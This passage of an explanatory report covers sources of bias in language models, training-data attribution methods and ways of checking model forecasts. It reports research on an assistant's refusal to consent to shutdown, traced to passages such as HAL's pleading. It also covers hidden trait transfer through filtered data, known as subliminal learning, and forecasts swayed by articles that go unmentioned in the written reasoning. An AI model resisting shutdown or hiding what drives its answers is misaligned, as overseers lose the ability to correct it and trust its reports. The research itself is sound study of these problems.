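where $s$ is the evidence from the rest of the file and $d$ is the contribution of the district, 0.41 for Millbrook and −0.41 for Ashford. When the rest of the file is evenly balanced, $s$ is zero and the two applicants get 60% and 40%. When the rest of the file alone would give 10%, they get 14% and 7%. The same skew in the corpus thus matters most in borderline cases.

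A model can serve a group worse even if its training data contains nothing negative about that group. Razeghi and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that models' numerical reasoning depends strongly on how often the relevant terms occur in the pretraining data. An applicant whose income is in a rarely mentioned currency might get worse advice for that reason alone. Product recommendations may also favor brands that appear often in the data.

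When a group hardly appears in the corpus, its observed refusal rate can differ widely from the true rate by chance. If only five stories mention a third district and four end in refusal, the observed rate is 80%, but a true rate of 40% would still produce four or more refusals about 9% of the time. If no stories mention the district, the model has to rely on whatever it learned about places with similar names or descriptions.

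Post-training adds the raters' preferences to what the model learned from the corpus. If raters prefer cautious advice about self-employed applicants, the model's advice about those applicants becomes more cautious, even if the corpus contains no such pattern. Post-training can also skew the probabilities in a model's forecasts.

### Why deleting the attribute leaves its proxies

The bank might respond by deleting the district from every file. Suppose half of its applicants live in each district, and a textile mill employs many of them. Of the applicants who work at the mill, 80% live in Millbrook, compared with 20% of the others. A model that has learned these regularities can still estimate the district from the employer. For a mill worker with an otherwise balanced file, the probability of "decline" is

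$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%,$$

and for everyone else it is 44%. Twelve of the original twenty points remain between the two kinds of file. Mill workers who live in Ashford now bear the disadvantage as well, although the stories about Ashford were favourable.

The employer is a proxy, meaning it partly stands in for the deleted information. Proxies can be more informative together. If the file also names an equally informative school, and school and employer are independent within each district, an applicant with both has a 94% chance of living in Millbrook. The gap between applicants with both and applicants with neither is almost 18 points. Deleting the word "Millbrook" from the corpus before training would not solve the problem either, because the model could learn to associate the mill with refusals directly.

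The wording of an application can be a proxy too. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found little open racial prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. The bias was particularly strong in models trained on human ratings. The bank can delete a line of the file, but to remove a dialect it would have to rewrite the applicant's words, which could change their meaning.

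### Searching the corpus for the same words

To find out whether documents like the Millbrook stories affected a verdict, an investigator needs training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples made an output more likely. The method that takes the least computation is to search the training data for the output's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data. The largest of these models has 32 billion weights, and the system searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in its training data.

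The program is fast because it uses an index built beforehand, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would fall in that order. One of the two neighbouring entries must be the longest match, so each starting point in the model's answer needs only one lookup. The program discards matches that lie inside longer ones, then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which favours long matches with unusual words. It retrieves up to ten passages for each match and ranks them by their similarity to the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on a computer without graphics processors but with 40 terabytes of fast storage for the index.

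In one example, the system found the source documents for a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle. In another, it matched the line "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. It also found a calculation step from a solution to a competition problem word for word in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. A loan guide may contain "two missed payments in the past year" without having affected the verdict, and stories that did affect it may use different words. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on program code whose variables had been renamed. The system worked well on seven-token fragments, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matches, and the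 true source no longer ranked first. The word "decline" itself presumably occurs in so many documents that the applicant would learn nothing from a match.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen to an output if the training data contained one more copy of a document. It doesn't require any shared wording. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "decline" on a given file, the influence of document $z$ is

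$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ for the penalty on the document. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how a small increase in each weight would change that penalty. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. The gradient $\nabla f$ shows how the same increases would change the log-probability of "decline". The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the document's effect on weights that can't change much without raising that average penalty.

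Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it slightly changes the log-probability of "decline" at a rate of 2 and the penalty on a Millbrook story at a rate of −3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, one extra copy of the story would raise the log-probability by about 1.5/1,000. If the curvature were 8, the effect would be half as large.

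For Gemma 3 27B, $H$ would have more than 700 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute or invert it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with two matrices of 16 million each, plus some corrections. The paper applies EK-FAC to the MLP blocks of Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion weights.

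The researchers still had to compute a gradient for every candidate document. They did this for at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens, which is only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They investigated dozens of outputs at once so that they could reuse the same gradients for all of them.

One of the outputs was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were about unrelated subjects, such as bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was from a novel in which the computer HAL pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in the desert. The larger model had apparently drawn on the theme of these passages rather than their wording, so text matching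 would have missed the connection.

A passage had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. On this evidence, a story that describes missed payments and then a refusal could affect the loan verdict, but one that reports the refusal before the reasons for it would have little effect.

The formula assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights could reduce the average penalty, but developers of large models stop before then. In practice it estimates something slightly different, which is how the weights would shift if training put extra emphasis on the document while keeping the weights and the model's other predictions close to what they are. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this shift, not against the results of retraining. They studied only pretrained models, so their results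 can help explain how a refusal to be shut down became a possible answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

### Following the training steps or retraining

Another family of methods uses saved copies of the model from different points in training. TracIn, which Barez and colleagues describe, adds up how far each step that reduced the penalty on a document would also have reduced the penalty on the output:

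$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Here $z'$ is the loan file followed by "decline", $\theta_t$ are the weights in saved copy $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps at that point. The product is positive when learning from the document also makes "decline" more likely. The method doesn't use the Hessian, but it needs the saved copies and can miss what happened in training between them.

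Retraining is the most direct approach. The "datamodels" method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits an equation that predicts the output from the documents included:

$$\hat f(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

Here $S$ is the subset and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of document $i$. TRAK avoids most of this training by approximating the model with a simpler one and averaging over a few trained copies. According to Barez and colleagues, it achieves similar quality with much less computation. *TRAK* (2023) reports a test of the method on Google's mT5 language model. The researchers trained the model further on a set of abstracts, identified the facts it could state only after this training, and tested whether the method could retrieve the abstracts that expressed them.

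Retraining is also the best test of methods that need less computation. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three existing models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training without one of the passages, doing this for 50 different passages. On GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, the estimates from a method that follows the training steps had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real effects of leaving passages out. The largest model in this test had 7 billion weights. The result is encouraging, but the training had only 16 updates, and errors have much more time to accumulate in pretraining.

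| Method and use | Largest model | Data examined | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching, OLMoTrace | 32 billion weights | 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds per answer, after indexing |
| Influence functions, Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million passages | One gradient per passage, shared among outputs |
| Influence functions, dattri-LLM speed test | 110 billion | 512 passages | Four data-centre graphics processors |
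| Following training steps, dattri-LLM accuracy test | 7 billion | 512 passages | One graphics processor, plus retraining for the check |

The 110 billion in the table is a model size at which the calculation fits on the hardware, but it isn't evidence that anyone has explained an output of a model that large.

### Why there is no short list of sources

Grosse and colleagues found that influence is concentrated, but not nearly enough to trace a verdict to the one or two documents an applicant probably expects. In their 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. In a scan of 10 million passages, 1% is 100,000. Reading them at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours and could still leave most of the positive influence unexplained.

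No individual passage had a large effect. On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. No passage scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs they plotted, and scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare. They conclude that the model learned these outputs from many passages combined.

The Millbrook example shows why this is likely for social bias too. Removing one of the 600 stories about refusals changes the share only from 60% to 59.96%. The newspaper's coverage as a whole produced the shift, so an investigator would do better to add up influence over groups of documents, such as court reports or complaints about banks. Barez and colleagues mention recent work that attributes behaviour to concepts represented inside the model rather than to individual documents, which might give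 shorter answers. Influence is concentrated in particular documents when the model has memorised a text, and OLMoTrace is good at finding those documents.

### Pretraining or post-training

Even when a bias can't be traced to particular documents, it may be possible to tell which stage of training introduced it. The cleanest test is to change the data at one stage and keep everything else the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes close to this. The researchers took two pretrained models with different biases and post-trained each one separately on each of two sets of example answers. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the biases came from pretraining. Most of the biases were errors of judgement known from psychology, but some were social stereotypes. The study may underestimate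 what full post-training can do, because it used only two pretrained models and a form of post-training that takes little compute and changes relatively few weights.

Other studies compare the same model before and after a stage of training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) classed 17.8% of a pretrained model's outputs as biased. The share rose to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 51.5% after training on results that a computer can check. The increases were mainly in what the paper calls shallow bias, while what it calls deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level of 9.8%. Such comparisons show when a bias appears or grows, but not which training examples caused it.

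Post-training seems to be the main source of some biases. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues this about bias in how models judge conflicts between countries, and finds that the language of the prompt can amplify that bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies answers that change in response to a cue, as in the planted-cue tests. Models with only pretraining almost never followed the cues. Their activations already contained the corresponding direction, but post-training made it three to five times stronger and gave it a reliable effect on the answer.

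Social bias in decisions about people comes partly from pretraining and partly from post-training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites work on hiring in which models with post-training favoured women and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while the effects in purely pretrained models were much weaker. These weaker effects are hard to interpret, because a model that has not learned to answer questions may answer so erratically that a bias is difficult to detect. Post-training can also change how a model responds to an explicit mention of race while barely changing how it responds to dialect, so someone who tested only explicit mentions would wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the bias.

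The training stages are also not fully separate. The paper on cue-induced biases notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier, post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A preference that raters had introduced into an earlier model could therefore enter Qwen2.5 during pretraining.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up such a preference from text that an earlier model wrote, even when reading the text does not reveal it. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student", a fresh copy of the same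 model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that it also occurred with program code and written reasoning instead of numbers. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the teacher answered a wide range of questions.

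The numbers contain a trace of the preference, although no reader would recognise it. Schrodi and colleagues found that when teachers with different favourite animals always choose their most likely token, their sequences differ at only a few tokens. The effect largely disappears when the student does not learn from those tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and that the student acquires a similar shift by learning to imitate the numbers.

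How far this matters outside the laboratory is in dispute. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The width $r$ of the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In one experiment, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. Training raised this to 50.4% with a width of 32 but only to 10.3% with a width of 512, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the standard instruction that precedes each conversation. When the test omitted that instruction, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Other researchers also found the effect only with narrow corrections, but they consider this a clue to the mechanism rather than a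 sign that the effect is artificial. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the results for its models do not settle the question.

Ordinary text can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text, and student models were trained on the paraphrases after filters had removed any sign of the preference. Of the five animal preferences tested, two passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The experiments do not show that a prejudice about borrowers' religion would spread the same way, but a bank that trains a model on another model's loan summaries could not rule this out by searching the summaries for mentions of religion.

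Influence functions should help here because they do not depend on what a text appears to be about. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three models with three animals each. They worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and the dog, where training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores produced as strong a preference as training on everything. The scores separated harmful from harmless data less clearly for the elephant. Scoring entire number sequences instead of single tokens had almost no effect on OLMo-3-7B except for the dog. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences. The tokens at which differently instructed teachers diverge were usually a better guide, but an auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for cannot build the other teachers needed to find them.

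### What undisclosed data keeps outsiders from checking

All these methods need the training data, and most need the weights. Outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models. They cannot count how often the corpus links a district with refusals, check whether it contains enough text about a group, or learn whom the developer hired to rate answers and what instructions those raters received. They also cannot find out whether another model wrote part of the data.

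Even developers who publish their models' weights often withhold what researchers need to compare stages of training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines eight post-training versions of Olmo 3. The study was also meant to follow bias through pretraining, but the latest models of this type came without saved copies from that stage.

*A Blacker Black Box* (2025), a blog post by someone who has built models of consumer behaviour, argues that a language model's training data makes it more opaque than a conventional credit model. The credit model may use tens of thousands of variables, but the company knows what kinds of data these are and can maintain standards for them. A language model asked for investment advice in the style of Warren Buffett may have learned the style from Buffett and the ideas from horoscopes or day traders' blogs. The post calls training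 data scraped from the whole internet "effectively unknowable". OLMoTrace shows that this is too strong for models with public data, because anyone can search the data for a suspected source, even though 4.6 trillion tokens are too many to read.

Outsiders can study open models in place of closed ones, but a bias that comes from one company's raters or filters may not exist in another company's model. Liu and colleagues point out that any provider with access to its full training data could run a system like OLMoTrace. A developer could therefore search its corpus for a regulator and report the number of matches without publishing the data, though the regulator would have to trust the developer to search the whole corpus.

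## Checking a forecast

An analyst who gets a forecast that the central bank is 70% likely to cut its rate by the end of June can check it against the outcome, even though she cannot inspect the developer's training data. With enough past forecasts, she can measure how often a model is right without knowing how it works. Some recommendations are harder to check, because a bank that declines a loan applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

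How well models forecast depends heavily on the kind of question. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from the same year in which models trained for forecasting rivalled or outperformed people on prediction markets and open-ended questions. But in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), six models did no better than chance at predicting whether particular scientific results would appear. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial problems with all the relevant data in the prompt. GPT-5.5 made no errors in the simplest cases when it could reason first.

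*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) had models forecast 1,367 events before they happened. Many of the models gave probabilities that fitted the outcomes well, but they took in new information more slowly than prediction markets did as an event drew near. The models also received the latest market prices, so the test doesn't measure how well they would have forecast without them. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra, and they may understate what the best current models can do.

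### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on. Suppose a model gave 50 events a probability of 90%, and 40 of them happened. It gave another 50 events a probability of 60%, and 30 of them happened. The model is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%, because only 80% of those events happened.

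The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share that happened}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b\,\big|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, which contains forecasts with similar probabilities. In the example, half the forecasts have a gap of 0.1 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.05.

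A forecaster can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Since 70 of the 100 events happened, someone who said 70% every time would have an ECE of zero but could not help the analyst tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

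$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model (50 forecasts at 90%, 50 at 60%) | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| The same model with 90% corrected to 80% | 0 | 0.200 |
| Someone who always says 70% | 0 | 0.210 |

The model beats the person who always says 70% despite its worse calibration, and correcting its overconfidence improves it a little more.

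A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

If an event has a true probability of $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where lower is better. The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by stating the true probability, but can't change the second, which is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70% and 0.0475 for one at 95%. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore get a better score than an excellent one with hard questions.

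Leaderboards can also reward overconfidence when many questions depend on one event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from 2023, with the presidential election a toss-up. A forecaster who bets everything on one candidate will score very well half the time. If the election decided every question, giving 95% to each outcome that follows from that candidate's win would produce a Brier score of 0.0025 after a win and 0.9025 after a loss. The average, about 0.45, is far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout, but the overconfident forecaster has a much better chance of ranking first.

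All these measures describe a set of forecasts. If the bank doesn't cut its rate, the 70% forecast was not necessarily wrong. To tell a true rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, the analyst needs the outcomes of roughly 90 of the model's 70% forecasts on similar questions.

### News articles that move a forecast

A track record cannot show what produced the 70% this time. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning shows it. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which the company Eternis made by training the open model Qwen3-8B to forecast. Each question is open-ended and has a short answer, such as the name of the stadium that will host a football match. Most prompts also contain five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

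For each of 354 questions, the main test averaged the stated probabilities from three runs of the full prompt, then did the same with one article removed at a time. Removing an article changed the average by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs, so an analyst reading it could not have told that the article mattered.

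The number of hidden influences is uncertain, partly because Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and sequences of characters. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" in a long text would barely change this measure. They corrected the measure for chance variation between runs, but used a fixed 5-point threshold for the forecast. Averages of three runs can differ by that much even when no article is removed. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 5 points, this would happen about 22% of the time, compared with the 35% they observed. Some of the 460 changes may therefore be noise, which would not be expected to affect the reasoning. On the other hand, the test uses only the stated probability, so it misses cases where the model switched to a different answer with the same confidence.

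The researchers also added a misleading article, written by another model, to each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of the questions, adopted it without citing it in 2.5%, and mentioned the article but resisted it in 15%. The 81% is more alarming for an analyst than the 2.5%, because it shows that the forecaster was honest about its source but hardly questioned whether the source was reliable.

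The articles also account for much of the model's accuracy. The model answered correctly 86% to 94% of the time when the correct answer appeared in them, and 26% to 33% of the time when it did not.

### What the model knows before it reasons

In another experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the researchers closed the reasoning section before the model had written anything in it, so that it had to answer immediately. This answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from a different news source. The model's stated confidence was similar with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points.

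The 67% may understate how much the model settles in advance, because its answers vary from run to run. With full reasoning, individual runs of the 8-billion-weight model agreed with that model's most common answer at most 66% of the time. The two figures come from different models and calculations, but complete agreement was probably never realistic. For many forecasts, then, the written reasoning mostly elaborates on an answer the model would have given without it.

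The model's immediate answers, given before it reasons, can warn that a forecast is unreliable. The researchers measured how widely the model spread its probability over different candidate answers. After reasoning, the model was right about 56% of the time on the third of questions where its probability was most concentrated, but only 13% of the time on the third where it was most spread out. Reasoning barely helped on the most spread-out third, and the articles seldom contained the right answer, so better evidence would help more there than longer reasoning.

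The model's activations also contain information about whether its answer is right. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether the answer was right. For the 8-billion-weight model, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 compared with 0.093. But when given one right and one wrong answer, both picked out the right one about 76% of the time.

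An analyst without the model's weights could probably get much of the benefit of a probe by recording how often the model is right at each probability it states. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. Anyone who kept such a record could read "93%" as 70%. The researchers tried this kind of correction on mathematics problems. One model's corrected probabilities were slightly better calibrated than the probe's, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 against 0.143. But two larger GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu gained more from probes. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.102 and was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

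The probe's reading also changed when articles were removed. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time, so a developer could use the probe to flag forecasts for closer inspection. This agreement is weaker evidence that the hidden influences are real, because if the probe read the same runs that produced the probabilities, a run that happened to be more confident could have raised both the reading and the probability.

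Sarfati and his co-authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and Eternis, which made the forecasting models, so both companies stand to gain from the results. Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed its work. The tests of articles and immediate answers used only the two Eternis models. A frontier model that runs its own searches and can revise its plan may gain more from reasoning than a small model that reads five fixed articles, and may be better at spotting a false article. The analyst can repeat the article test on any model that accepts a prompt, but she needs access to the model's weights to use the probes.

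### Asking for both sides of an event

A model that gives a 70% chance of a rate cut may, in a new conversation, also give a 45% chance of no cut. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, turn the search for such contradictions into a benchmark. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar matters. One describes a student who has attended most classes but feels less sure of some topics. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student does not. Their measure, which they call Skew, is

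$$\text{Skew} = P_{\text{success}} - (100 - P_{\text{failure}}) = P_{\text{success}} + P_{\text{failure}} - 100.$$

A positive Skew is interpreted as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. The choice of model mattered much more than the language of the question.

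The formula can classify a forecast as pessimistic when it is optimistic in the ordinary sense. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism. But if the true chance of success is 60%, the model has overestimated success by 10 points and underestimated failure by 25, as an optimist would.

A little algebra shows why. Let $q$ be the true chance of success in percent, $o$ the model's optimism, and $m$ a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. Then

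$$P_{\text{success}} = q + o + m, \qquad P_{\text{failure}} = (100 - q) - o + m, \qquad \text{Skew} = 2m.$$

Optimism cancels out of the Skew unless it distorts the answer to one of the two questions more than the other. If the true chance of success is 60%, a consistently optimistic model that gives 70% for success and 30% for failure has a Skew of zero. A model that gives 70% and 50% overrates both outcomes equally and has a Skew of +20.

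Cho and Koshiyama partly anticipate this objection. They separately measure how far the average answer to each question is from 50%, and call it "compound overclaim" when both averages are above 50%. They say that GPT-5.4-mini's positive Skew comes from this joint inflation rather than from directional optimism, and that Skew measures internal consistency rather than distance from the truth. But they call the model optimistic in their main results, and the same breakdown raises doubts about the other models for which they report it.

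| Model | Average chance given to success | Average chance given to failure | Skew (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Under the paper's definitions, a classical optimist's forecasts would average above 50% for success and below 50% for failure. None of the six models fits. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have a positive Skew, average below 50% for success and above 50% for failure, which the paper defines as pessimism. Haiku's 49.8% for success is practically 50%, though. Even this breakdown depends on 50% being the right average for the scenarios, and nobody knows the true chances.

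A better control would be pairs in which neither outcome is good news, such as whether the north or the south of a country will supply the next head of a committee. If the answers still added up to more than 100%, optimism could not be the reason. The models had no Skew on the study's neutral items about dice and cards, but they could calculate those probabilities or copy them from the prompt.

The results are still useful as a measure of inconsistency. An analyst who asks GPT-5.4 only how likely the bank is to cut its rate may get a higher probability than one who asks how likely it is not to and subtracts the answer from 100. With Sonnet 4.6, the first analyst may get the lower probability.

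Post-training seems to affect this tendency, but not always in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. For example, it went from +16.1 to −0.1 for Qwen3-14B and from −3.1 to +12.2 for Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 40% of the answers from the two larger pretrained models were unusable and there are only four pairs. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness.

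Small changes in the prompt had larger effects than most of these biases. Adding one favourable sentence to a scenario, instead of an unfavourable one, raised GPT-5.4's estimate by about 20 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 26. Some change is reasonable, since a founder's ten years of experience, for example, is evidence, but a forecast can depend heavily on what the analyst happens to include.

### Forecasts of scientific results

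Wu and colleagues built their questions from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. On results that appeared after the models' training data ended, the best model, GPT-5.4, chose the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described result would appear by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. All six were overconfident on these yes/no questions, with expected calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

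The yes/no questions are specific. One asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 said no, but the study appeared. It then said yes, also wrongly, to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on results published before its training data ended, so some of the difficulty must come from telling a real finding from a close imitation rather than from predicting the future. The result is a good reason to distrust a yes/no answer about a particular experiment, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast interest rates.

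In a small comparison using the same evidence about 100 results in AI research, people answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the results had come out. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any results they recognised, but memory may still have influenced some answers.

The models also predicted that results would appear later than they did, with a median error ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The way the researchers chose the questions could explain at least part of this. Suppose a result is equally likely to appear at any time in the next four years. A sensible forecast is two years. But if the data set contains only results that appeared within the first year, they took six months on average, and the forecast looks 18 months too late. Questions set before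 the outcome is known avoid this problem. For one such question, the models had to predict when AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use. This happened in May 2026, and all the models predicted a later date, but one question is too little evidence to show whether they generally predict too late.

### "Predicting" events the model has already seen

Backtesting, or testing a forecaster on past events, is fast because the outcomes are already known. An analyst could test a model on every rate decision since 2000 in a day, but the model's training data probably covers all of them, so its answers may reflect recall rather than forecasting skill.

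Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o to predict whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after the model's actual training cutoff in October 2023, accuracy was 40%. That figure is imprecise because it covers at most about nine quarters, but real forecasting skill would be unlikely to disappear so suddenly. The model could also recall exact stock-index levels and unemployment rates for particular dates.

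The problem would remain even if the model had scored badly. Let $Q$ be a question about what happens after date $t$, and let $f$ give the model's answer. The researcher wants the answer of a model trained only on text from before $t$, but observes the answer of one trained on later text as well:

$$\text{wanted: } f(Q;\ \theta_t), \qquad \text{observed: } f(Q;\ \theta_{\text{all}}).$$

The weights $\theta_t$ don't exist unless somebody trains that model. A correct answer from the existing model could come from skill or memory, while a wrong one could come from a lack of skill or from imitating a worse forecaster, as prompted, despite having memorized the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the outputs alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. For the same reason, training a model to "forget" an event is not a convincing remedy, because the training may only keep the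 memorized outcome out of the model's answers.

Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising the company and period. In one test, GPT-4o was given the transcript of a company's call with investors, with every name, number, place and date replaced by a label. It still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the test.

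A model's memory of later events can also distort tasks that don't look like forecasts. Suppose the analyst has a model rate the tone of newspaper articles from 2007 about the housing market, to see whether tone predicts prices. A model trained on text about the crash of 2008 may rate a cheerful article as worrying, even though the article itself contains no information about the crash.

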